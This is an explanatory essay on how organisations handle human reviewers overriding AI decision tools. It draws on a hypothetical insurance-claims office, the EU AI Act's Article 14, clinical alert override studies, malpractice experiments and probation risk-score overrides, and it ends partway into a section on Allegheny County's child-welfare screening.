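# What should happen when a human reviewer disagrees with an AI system

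## What counts as disagreement and what can follow from it

Many organisations that use an AI system to help make decisions have a reviewer, a person who checks the system's output before or after it takes effect and can overrule it. A radiologist may correct the software's reading of a scan, and a recruiter may bring back an applicant whom the software ranked too low for an interview. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject, change or reverse an AI output. It determines what happens to that patient or applicant, at least for the moment, but does not show whether the reviewer was right or whether the software is making the same mistake elsewhere.

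A hypothetical office decides 10,000 claims a month for water damage to homes. An AI system processes the claim form, photographs and attached documents, then recommends either paying a certain sum or refusing the claim. Ten reviewers each check about 50 recommendations a working day, which gives them about nine minutes per claim. No decision goes out until a reviewer approves it.

The office bought the system from a software company. Under the European Union's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the company is the provider, meaning that it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. An office that built its own tool would be both. The reviewers work for the deployer, but the people who could change the model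 usually work for the provider, so a correction may have to pass from one organisation to the other before it can improve the model.

A homeowner claims €4,200 from an insurer after a ceiling collapses. The AI system recommends refusal because it classifies the stains in the photographs as slow damp, which the policy excludes. The reviewer opens the attachments, finds a plumber's invoice for a burst pipe, dated the day after the collapse, and approves the payment. If the office reviews 10,000 outputs that month and its override rate (the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override) is 4%, hers is one of 400 overrides.

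### Rejections, edits, reversals and appeals

In the ceiling claim the reviewer rejected the output. The refusal never left the building and the homeowner never heard of it.

A reviewer who edits an output keeps part of it and changes the rest. If the system had recommended a payment of €2,900, the reviewer might have agreed to pay but raised the sum to €4,200. An office that counts only rejections will miss this disagreement, although it may matter more to the homeowner than many rejections do.

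A reversal comes after the output has taken effect. Suppose the reviewer approves the refusal on Monday and notices the invoice on Thursday. By then the homeowner has the letter and may have borrowed money for the repair. The office now has to undo the decision and its consequences, which it can do only because someone looked at the closed file again.

The homeowner starts an appeal, and someone other than the reviewer decides it. A successful appeal is therefore not an override, and it does not always count against the AI system. If the reviewer agreed with the system's refusal, a successful appeal counts against both of them. If she overrode a recommendation to pay, it supports the system's recommendation. Appeals also provide lopsided evidence, because a homeowner whom the office wrongly refused may well appeal, but one whom it wrongly paid will not.

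Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, makes a finer distinction between changing a decision and changing the data, thresholds or rules behind it. The reviewer could overwrite "refuse" with "pay", or she could correct the cause of damage from "gradual" to "burst pipe" and run the system again. The homeowner gets the same money either way, but the corrected entry shows where the error was. Herrmann's taxonomy also covers changes that affect certain types of future case, or several interdependent cases at once, such as the homeowner's claim and that of the downstairs neighbour whose kitchen flooded from the same pipe.

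Overriding a system is not always the same as disagreeing with it. In one of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator receives an automated warning that a pump is about to fail. She has a spare pump ready, so she deliberately ignores the warning to find out how reliable the predictions are. She has rejected the output without believing it is wrong. Similarly, when a homeowner phones the claims office with a document that was never in the file, the reviewer overrides a refusal that may have been sound given the evidence the system had.

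The reverse also happens. A reviewer can doubt a recommendation and approve it anyway because her nine minutes are up. Or she may never doubt it because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Herrmann also discusses the opposite fault, under-trust, which leads people to spend effort on checks that a reliable system does not need. A low override rate is therefore hard to interpret, since the system may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped checking. How often overrides prove right (override accuracy) needs separate evidence.

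### Facts, policy and values

The disagreement over the ceiling claim is about whether the pipe burst, which is a question of fact. An invoice, a phone call to the plumber or a visit to the house can settle it. If the system was wrong, the remedy is better data or a better model.

In a slightly different version of the claim, everyone accepts that the pipe leaked for three weeks inside a wall, where nobody could have seen it. The policy excludes "gradual damage". The system's recommendation treats three weeks as gradual, but the reviewer thinks the exclusion covers only leaks the owner could have noticed. More evidence about the pipe will not resolve this disagreement. Somebody with authority over the rule has to decide what it means, and until then two reviewers may decide the same claim differently. Training the model on the reviewer's correction before that decision would be a mistake,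 because it would build one employee's reading of the rule into every later recommendation.

In another version of the case, the homeowner reported the damage after the 60-day limit because he was in hospital. The reviewer doesn't dispute the dates or the rule but still thinks a refusal would be wrong. This is a disagreement about values. A less visible disagreement of this kind is about which errors are worse. The provider may have set the system to refuse doubtful claims to keep out fraud, while the reviewer would rather pay a few dishonest claimants than turn away an honest one. An inspection or a closer reading of the policy can't resolve either disagreement. Whoever is responsible for the office's priorities has to decide, which might be its management or, in a public scheme, a ministry or parliament. They could adopt a hardship rule that leaves such cases to the reviewer's discretion.

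*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts judgements about justice and fairness among the tasks of human oversight, alongside detecting inaccurate outputs. By that account, a reviewer who overrides the system on grounds of fairness is acting within her job. But she may not know whether her disagreement is about facts, policy or values. Sympathy for a man in hospital, for example, can make a stain look more like damage from a burst pipe. A rough test is to ask whether she would still object if she and the system had the same complete and correct file. If not, the disagreement was about facts. If she would, but a clear ruling on the rule's meaning would satisfy her, it was about policy. If she would still object after the ruling, it was about values.

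### The case, the class and the system

An organisation can respond to an override at the level of the single case, the class of similar cases, or the whole system.

For the single case, the office pays the €4,200 and may stop there. It may also want to know whether the reviewer or the system was right, because the override does not prove the system wrong (the invoice could be a forgery). A further judgement that settles this is called adjudication. For example, a senior assessor might ring the plumber. If the reviewer cannot tell a burst pipe from slow damp, the office can send the claim to a building surveyor. Sending a disputed or difficult case to someone with more expertise or authority is called specialist routing.

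Asking why the system missed the invoice can reveal the class of affected claims. Suppose the system cannot extract text from documents that homeowners photograph with a phone, and 150 claims a month include such documents. The office can then attach an unreliability flag to the class, which tells later users not to rely on those outputs. It can also review earlier refusals in the class, some of which went to homeowners whose reviewer did not open the attachment.

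Other responses change the system or its use. The office can send its corrected cases to the provider, which retrains the model on them. This is an example of a feedback loop, the path by which human corrections change a model, its settings or its instructions. The office can also adopt a review trigger, a rule fixed in advance that opens an investigation of the model when disagreement reaches a set level or pattern, for instance when reviewers override more than 8% of refusals in a fortnight. It can also suspend the system until stated conditions are met. The office might suspend only one use case, meaning one defined task, setting and group of users for which it approved the system, and keep using the system for simple claims. It then needs a fallback, a procedure that does the work in the meantime. Here, reviewers would decide from the file alone, presumably at fewer than 50 claims a day.

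Most overrides should probably affect only the case at hand, since an office that investigated the model 400 times a month would do little else. But somebody has to look at the overrides together, because individual reviewers can easily miss a recurring error. The 150 claims with photographed documents come to 15 per reviewer per month, less than one per working day. Each reviewer can correct all of hers and consider them an occasional nuisance, without knowing that nine colleagues are doing the same.

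Herrmann argues that people should not have to intervene routinely, and that if they do, the organisation would do better to replace or reconfigure the AI system. He offers this as a design principle and does not specify how often counts as "routinely".

### Oversight as a control loop

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Gaube and colleagues separate the task (here, deciding claims with the AI system) from its oversight, which they model as a control loop. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risks against the goals of oversight, decide what to do, and intervene. They then monitor the task as changed by the intervention, and the loop repeats. A thermostat works on the same principle, reading the temperature and switching the boiler on or off in response.

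They argue that oversight often needs at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, which is the reviewers' work in the claims office. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs over days or weeks and can lead to recalibration, redesign or retraining, or to changes in how the staff work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In an override, the layers connect because a front-line overseer can flag a risk to the systemic layer when she cannot deal with it herself. The reviewer can pay the ceiling claim, but she cannot make the software extract text from a photographed invoice, so she flags that problem to someone who can get it fixed.

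These layers describe who is watching and over what period, so they do not correspond exactly to the case, the class and the system. For example, a compliance officer might insist that one claim be corrected.

A hypothetical radiology example shows how one override can lead to a suspension. A radiologist notices an inaccurate output, judges it a risk to the patient, and changes the report. A clinical safety officer reviews the emerging pattern. A governance committee limits use of the AI system to certain patient groups. The clinical lead suspends it for the medical conditions where the problem occurred, informs the digital team, and reports to the vendor. The example specifies which person or body takes each step, a detail that many descriptions of "human in the loop" leave out.

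Gaube and colleagues stress that these are roles, and that one person may fill several. That is realistic for a small office, but a reviewer who both flags a pattern and investigates it needs time for the investigation. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process and wrote down who did what, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They also warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, and of an "illusion of control" where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

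The paper that proposes the framework tries it out in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics by filling in a template that documents who oversees what. This is decent evidence that the exercise reveals gaps, but not that organisations arranged in this way do less harm. The template also leaves the hard part, specifying decision thresholds and escalation procedures, to each organisation.

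### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, the category on which the Act places most of its requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

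Article 14 contains almost nothing about what happens after a reviewer overrides the system. It does not require the reviewer to give a reason, or anyone to record the override, settle who was right, warn other reviewers or tell the provider. The claims office could throw away all 400 of its corrections every month, and its reviewers would still have every power the article lists. The one partial exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so a single dissent can block action. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law treats it as disproportionate.

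Other parts of the Act fill some of these gaps. Separate provisions cover record-keeping and suspending use, and the Act defines post-market monitoring as the provider's work of collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out whether the system needs correction. An override surely counts as such experience, though the definition does not mention overrides.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams and found, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, that the Act combines detailed obligations with "limited operational guidance". They add that a provider that builds its product on another company's general-purpose model may lack the technical information it needs, which makes oversight harder for the deployer. If the claims software were built this way, the complaint about photographed invoices might have to pass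 through two companies before it reached anyone who could explain the fault. The Commission's planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, could fill in some of the practical detail.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national conformity-assessment arrangements were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products covered by Annex I.

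Whether Article 14 would bind the claims office depends on what sort of claims it decides and for whom. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page confirms that the Act places no obligations on minimal-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Oddly, this means a private company that ignores its reviewers' overrides and leaves an old system alone may stay outside the rules, while redesigning the system in response to them could bring it under the Act.

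## Recording an override so that it can be used

To pay the ceiling claim, the office's software needs to store only the reviewer's decision and the sum. A colleague who later wants to find out whether the reviewer was right, or why the system recommended a refusal, would also need to know what the system displayed, what else she looked at and what made her disagree.

Some details of an override are easy to lose. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, posted on a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026) asked whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode a confident AI recommendation, what the clinician saw, what confidence score the screen displayed and which model version was running. Another participant, Royce Priem, replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision and that no later paperwork can recover them. These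 are practitioners' opinions, and Phiri promotes her own record framework, but Priem is surely right. If the provider updates the model in March, nobody can find out in June what the January version displayed unless the software saved it.

A usable record of the ceiling claim might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Refuse; cause of damage "gradual" | Gives later readers the original to compare with the decision |
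| Confidence score | 0.91 | Separates confident errors from doubtful ones |
| Model version | 4.2, in use since 3 March | Shows whether an update brought the fault in |
| What the reviewer saw | First screen: recommendation, score, six photographs. Then attachment 3, the invoice | Shows what evidence she had |
| Decision | Override before the letter went out: pay €4,200, change cause to "burst pipe" | Shows what she changed, and that she was in time |
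| Reason code | Missed evidence in the file | Lets the office count similar cases |
| Reason in her own words | "Plumber's invoice says burst pipe. It's a phone photo, maybe the system can't read those" | Points to a possible cause |
| Time taken | 11 minutes | Helps to tell careful checks from hasty ones |
| Outcome | Empty at first. Three weeks later: "Plumber confirmed the repair, reviewer right" | Makes it possible to calculate override accuracy |

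The confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. If reviewers mostly overrule outputs with a score near 0.5, the score is at least a useful warning. Frequent overrides at 0.91 are more worrying, because reviewers have probably learned to check such outputs less carefully.

The entry on what the reviewer saw matters most when she agrees with the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who examines a short summary of code changes made by an AI agent. The tests pass, but the record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. A claims reviewer who never opens attachment 3 will approve the refusal, and her approval will look like a second opinion in the system's favour. The office therefore needs the same record for its 9,600 approvals a month as for its 400 overrides. It also needs the approval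 records to interpret review times. A single time of eleven minutes means little, because a phone call may have interrupted the review, but a reviewer who approves most refusals within 40 seconds is probably not reading the attachments.

The outcome is the hardest entry to obtain because it arrives weeks later, often from another department, and sometimes doesn't arrive at all. The software can fill in most of the other items automatically, but only the reviewer can supply the reason for the override.

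### Reason codes and free text

Hospitals have decades of experience with recording overrides. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks the order against the patient's record and displays an alert if, for example, two drugs interact badly. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, and many systems ask for a reason for the override. Most of these alerts come from hand-written rules, unlike the learned model in the claims office, but getting a useful reason from a busy person is much the same problem.

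A reason code is an option on a fixed list. Codes are quick to enter, and the office can count them across reviewers. Free text takes longer to write and to read, but it can contain an explanation that nobody thought of when drawing up the list.

Lists of reasons and free text can both fail badly. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh, where the software required physicians to pick a reason from a list. In 43% of cases they picked "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert, and in another 38% they picked the option for giving no reason. They added free text to fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The number of alerts probably explains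 much of this, since people who are interrupted often will enter whatever closes the box. On the wards, the software generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

The choice of codes matters too. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times. The list of codes let them answer that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. Apart from "other", it had no option for a doctor who thought the recommendation was wrong. Going by the codes, most overrides were postponements. In the 98 free-text comments, some doctors also disagreed with the recommendation or reported that the patient could not tolerate the drug.

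In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, an analysis of 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions, the most common override code was a promise to monitor the patient as recommended. This code records only an intention, so someone would have to check the chart to find out whether the monitoring took place. Doctors chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation only 18 times. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found many reasons stating that the alert was inaccurate. Some reasons deferred to another person, although other users often can't see such notes.

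For the claims office, a short list of reasons for overrides, based on what the office can do next, would probably work best. One code could cover evidence in the file that the system missed or misread, which the office would report to the provider. A second could cover a disputed reading of the policy, which would go to whoever interprets the policy, and a third could cover a result that seems unfair, which would go to management. A fourth could cover new information from outside the file, which nobody would need to follow up. Reviewers could enter any other reason in an optional text box, as long as somebody reads the entries.

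### Angry comments as fault reports

A student researcher reviewing alert overrides at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed that some of the comments were furious. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients already taking one called carvedilol. "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" wrote one user, and another comment on the same alert was "you are stupid". The alert was mistaken because the software classed carvedilol as an alpha/beta blocker, and the rule searched only for beta blockers.

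*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested whether comments like these could reveal faulty alerts systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them attracted ten or more comments. The researchers sampled up to 50 comments per rule, 4,868 in all, and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classed a rule as broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic, and as improvable if it had followed its logic but ignored something important in the chart. They found 62 broken rules and 13 improvable ones, together 27% of all the rules in use.

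A rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. But the researchers did not investigate the 162 rules with few or no comments, and they regard 27% as a lower bound.

Because there were 36,369 comments, the researchers also tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules by how likely they were to be faulty. The content of the comments was a far better guide than their frequency. A random order would have placed about 12 faulty rules in the top 20. Ranking by how often an alert drew a comment placed only eight there, while ranking by the share of comments that contained words or punctuation from a list of signs of annoyance placed 16. A simple statistical classifier trained on comments that a researcher had labelled by hand placed 17, but the labelling took much more work.

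The comments sometimes helped with the repair as well. One alert warned of low potassium in patients on digoxin, another heart drug, and users complained that the potassium was normal. The alert was firing whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" in place of a number. After the correction, alerts from that rule fell from 977 a week to 474. Comments can also expose a rule that has been wrong since it was introduced, which a hospital would miss if it only watched for sudden changes in the number of alerts.

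Until then the group had kept the comments for audit, and nobody who could fix the rules routinely read the comments. It now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the cranky ones highlighted. The comments average 25 characters, so reading them is manageable. An office with a learned model should expect a bit less from this method, because such a model has no written rule to look up and correct, but the comments might still identify the kind of claim it gets wrong.

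Larger volumes of comments need to be summarised. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee collected 85,886 override comments in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had two physicians and the language model GPT-4 separately summarise 3,919 comments on eight of its alerts. Five specialists in clinical software then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries averaged higher for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and the same for accuracy (4.5), and the researchers detected no invented content. GPT-4's summaries also averaged 4.0 for usefulness against 3.9, a difference that Liu and colleagues call significant although it missed their own threshold for significance.

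This was a small test of an older model, and newer ones would probably do at least as well. But a summary of complaints doesn't show which ones are justified. According to GPT-4's summary, doctors overrode an alert telling them to offer an overdose antidote because the patient already had a prescription for it. That could be a fault in the alert or a mistake by the doctors. Aaron and colleagues could distinguish faulty alerts from doctors' mistakes because they checked the patients' charts.

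### Disagreement that never reaches the log

A reviewer can act on her disagreement without overriding the system. Suppose she types the plumber's invoice into the claim form and runs the system again. This time it recommends payment and she approves, so the log records agreement. The log also misses her disagreement if she changes the recommended sum and the software files the claim under "approved". The office can catch both cases by saving the system's first output and automatically comparing it with the final decision.

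The log can also contain overrides without disagreement, like the one by Herrmann's plant operator. Many hospitals keep drugs in automated cabinets, and nurses can use an override to take a drug out before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, cites queues as one reason nurses use the override as a workaround. An alert's timing can also lead to such overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about patients' home medications that fires if a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. The physician who dismisses it may not disagree with its content.

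Productivity targets, which Gaube and colleagues warn about, undermine the log. A reviewer who has nine minutes per claim but spends fifteen on a doubtful refusal has to make up the time on the next few claims. Personal statistics can have a similar effect. If a manager questions everyone whose override rate is well above average, reviewers will learn to stay near the average, whatever the system does. The office could reduce this pressure by replacing names with codes in the records it uses to study the system, though a team of ten people may still guess who is who.

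### Legal liability for rejecting AI advice

Doctors' fear of blame includes the fear of a lawsuit. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one respondent worried that a patient would sue "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". The doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI system's assessment of a psychiatric patient.

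Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a doctor is not automatically negligent for declining to defer to a system that outperforms the average physician. The courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. But a court may infer negligence when a doctor departs from an established protocol without explanation, and if a party fails to preserve information under its control, the court may hold that against it too. Doctors who have a good reason for overriding the system therefore protect themselves by recording it.

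Few such disputes have reached the courts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Most of the evidence on how a lawsuit might go comes from experiments in which members of the public, acting as mock jurors, read an invented case and give a verdict.

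Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with cases of radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case of missed bleeding in the brain, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. That share fell to 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Telling participants the system's error rate helped the radiologists. In the version where both had missed the bleed, it reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. An organisation that records outcomes alongside overrides can calculate its own error rates, so its records could help to defend people who disagreed with the system.

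The team's next experiment varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. All 282 participants read that the AI system had correctly flagged the scan and that the radiologist had found no bleeding. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI, 74 of 140 did. Recording the reviewer's opinion before the output appears would thus be useful in court as well as for research, since it shows whether the output changed her mind. But it requires a second reading, and as AJMC (2026) notes, nobody knows whether it would help a radiologist when the AI system misses the abnormality.

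Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave participants a story about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. In the story, an AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision from 1 to 7. When the system recommended the standard dose, American adults rated accepting it 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. German adults and German physicians, whose opinions carry great weight in German malpractice cases, also rated acceptance as more reasonable. When the system recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable.

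However, a doctor who rejects the standard dose also gives an unusual one, so part of that gap may be a penalty for unusual treatment. A better comparison is between doctors who gave the same unusual dose. Americans rated them 5.16 if they were following the system's advice and 4.74 if they were going against it. German physicians made a similar distinction, while German laypeople made almost none (4.80 versus 4.73). The penalty for contradicting the system seems real, but its size depends on who is judging.

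Reviewers may also receive blame that people would rather put on the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a third of 199 mock jurors assigned some fault to an AI system. After the researchers told these jurors that the system could not legally bear fault, they often reassigned its share to the user or the victim.

In the medical experiments the patient was always harmed, so the results show only how people judge overrides that ended badly. Overrides that prevent harm rarely lead to a lawsuit. The experiments did not measure whether the risk of being sued makes doctors override less often. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, believes doctors have an incentive to override less. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he argues that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists,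 and that patients go through unnecessary scans and anxiety as a result. If he is right, hospital logs will contain too few overrides of false alarms, and the software will look more accurate than it is.

### Overrides in one direction only

Some organisations build this kind of imbalance into their rules. Spain's Interior Ministry runs a system called VioGén to monitor cases of domestic violence. A police officer answers questions about the woman who reported the violence and the man she accused, and the software calculates the risk that he will attack her again. The officer can raise the risk level but cannot lower it.

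There is a good argument for this, because wrongly lowering the level is a more serious error than wrongly raising it. If an officer wrongly lowers the level, a woman may lose protection she needs, whereas wrongly raising it uses limited police time that could have gone to another woman.

The rule still distorts the record. Suppose officers assess 1,000 cases and disagree with the software in 100 of them, thinking the risk level is too low in 40 and too high in 60. The log will contain 40 upward overrides and count the other 60 cases as agreement. An analyst using only the log would conclude that the software underestimates the risk, although most of the officers who disagreed thought the opposite. Retraining the software on those overrides would raise its estimates further. An officer might also answer the questions differently to get a lower level, which would corrupt the data as well as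 the log.

A police force could keep the protective rule and still get a fair record by recording the officer's opinion separately from the decision that takes effect. The officer would enter the level she thinks is right, and the force would apply the higher of her level and the system's. The same approach would suit a claims office that lets reviewers approve payments on their own but requires a manager's consent to refuse one.

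### The cost of asking for a reason

If the claims office requires a written reason for every override and each takes three minutes, its 400 overrides will take 20 hours a month. That is little compared with the 1,500 hours its reviewers spend on claims. But a reviewer who has already spent her nine minutes on a doubtful refusal can either accept the refusal with a click or spend another three minutes explaining why she disagrees. Some reviewers will accept it, most likely in the borderline cases where the office could have learned the most.

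An organisation may sometimes want that friction. A doctor who cannot say why she is dismissing a warning about a severe allergy should perhaps think again. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, lists required justifications for high-severity alerts among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue, but supports them only with single-site feasibility studies. Requiring a reason discourages both careless and sound overrides, so whether it does more good than harm depends on how often the overrides are right. The requirement can also produce millions of entries with hardly any reasons in them, as the Riyadh hospitals found.

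The claims office could reasonably ask for a single code when a reviewer overrides the system, let the decision take effect immediately, and request a fuller explanation later in the day for large claims and a random sample of the others. It could also ask reviewers to explain a random sample of their approvals, so that agreeing with the system isn't always less work than overriding it. Sampling 400 approvals a month at three minutes each would take another 20 hours.

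## How often the reviewer is right

Suppose that in one month 500 of the claims system's 10,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewers catch 60% of those, which is 300, but they also override 4% of the 9,500 correct ones, which is 380. Of their 680 overrides, 44% are right. The office ends the month with 580 errors, made up of the 200 the reviewers missed and the 380 they introduced, compared with 500 if there had been no review.

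These reviewers are 15 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. But correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides adds up to many mistakes.

The general formula needs three quantities. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override by mistake. Then:

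Override accuracy = *ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Share of final decisions that are wrong = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces the number of errors when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, when more than half of the overrides are right. The table starts with the example and then changes one number at a time.

| Case | Override accuracy | Errors without review | Errors after review |
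|---|---|---|---|
| The example (*e* = 5%, *c* = 60%, *f* = 4%) | 44% | 500 | 580 |
| Reviewers correct 80% of wrong outputs | 51% | 500 | 480 |
| Reviewers override only 2% of correct outputs | 61% | 500 | 390 |
| The system is wrong 10% of the time | 63% | 1,000 | 760 |
| The system is wrong 2% of the time | 23% | 200 | 472 |

The last two rows show that the same reviewers can improve the results of a poor system but worsen those of a good one. At their rates of correction and mistake, they fix as many errors as they introduce when the system is wrong 6.25% of the time. If the provider improves its model, reviewers who keep overriding as before will do more harm than they used to, and they may not notice.

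The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a homeowner does more harm than wrongly paying one, 580 errors can do less harm than 500. In the example, review reduces total harm if the average error that reviewers correct is at least 27% more harmful than the average error they introduce. The calculation also assumes that overriding a wrong output always produces a right decision, but a reviewer might spot that €2,900 is wrong and change it to €3,500, which is equally wrong.

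### Officers who raised the risk level

Federal probation officers in the United States supervise people who have left prison or been sentenced to probation. An officer scores each person on a form with 15 items, such as criminal record, work and drug use. The total, from 0 to 18 points, places the person in one of four risk levels. This points table is much simpler than the claims system. The officer may override the level, but only with a supervisor's approval each time.

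*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom officers assessed between August 2012 and July 2017, and tracks new arrests within two years of the assessment. Officers overrode the risk level for 27,480 of them (10.6%), and about 99% of those overrides raised it.

The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to compare how well the two sets of risk levels predicted new arrests. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest was given a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Among people with an override, the original levels had an AUC of 0.67 and the officers' levels had an AUC of 0.56.

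Much of this loss comes from one policy, which allowed officers to raise the level of anyone with a conviction for a sex offence. It accounts for 12,321 of the overrides, and 93% of those put the person in the top level. A scale that gives almost everyone the same value can't predict much, and the AUC for this group fell to 0.51. The 13,228 discretionary overrides, where the officer had to write a justification, are the fairer test of individual judgement. For these, the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63, but the officers still did slightly worse than the form.

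The written justifications suggest why. Over half of the reasons concerned things the form had already scored, such as drug use or criminal record, so the officers were probably counting them twice. Other reasons had little to do with risk. An earlier paper, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), covered 58,524 people in the same system. Officers mentioned location monitoring in 13% of discretionary overrides and the collection of fines or other payments in 10%. Both make more work for the officer but don't make the person more dangerous.

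The supervisors' approval evidently did not guarantee accuracy, although they may have rejected some worse requests. The fact that the overrides raised the risk level does not fully explain the less accurate predictions either. Cohen and colleagues cite a Canadian study of 3,646 people in which most of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and prediction also got worse. They still advise against banning overrides, partly because officers who cannot override the level might manipulate the answers on the form.

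One serious difficulty with the federal result is that a higher level means closer supervision, which may itself prevent crimes. If an officer correctly judges a man to be dangerous, and watching him closely keeps him out of trouble, her override will look like a mistake in the data. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels. But both sets describe the same 27,480 people, so the two rates would match however well the supervision worked.

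*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines parole in Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 determines which of three levels of supervision is recommended. The study covers 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between levels. It uses the random assignment of parole officers to separate the effect of an override from differences between the people who receive one and those who don't. The study found that overrides to a stricter level reduced new arrests, while overrides to a milder level had no significant effect. In the raw figures, 55% of people with a stricter override had a new arrest within three years, compared with 62% of those whose officer followed the recommendation.

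This is a working paper, and one of its two authors works for the agency it studies. It also leaves open whether the officers picked the right people or whether stricter supervision would have reduced arrests for anybody. Still, its findings mean the federal figures probably make officers look worse than they were.

### Screeners who saw past a faulty score

When someone phones the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the worker has usually also had a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, that predicts how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", but the worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

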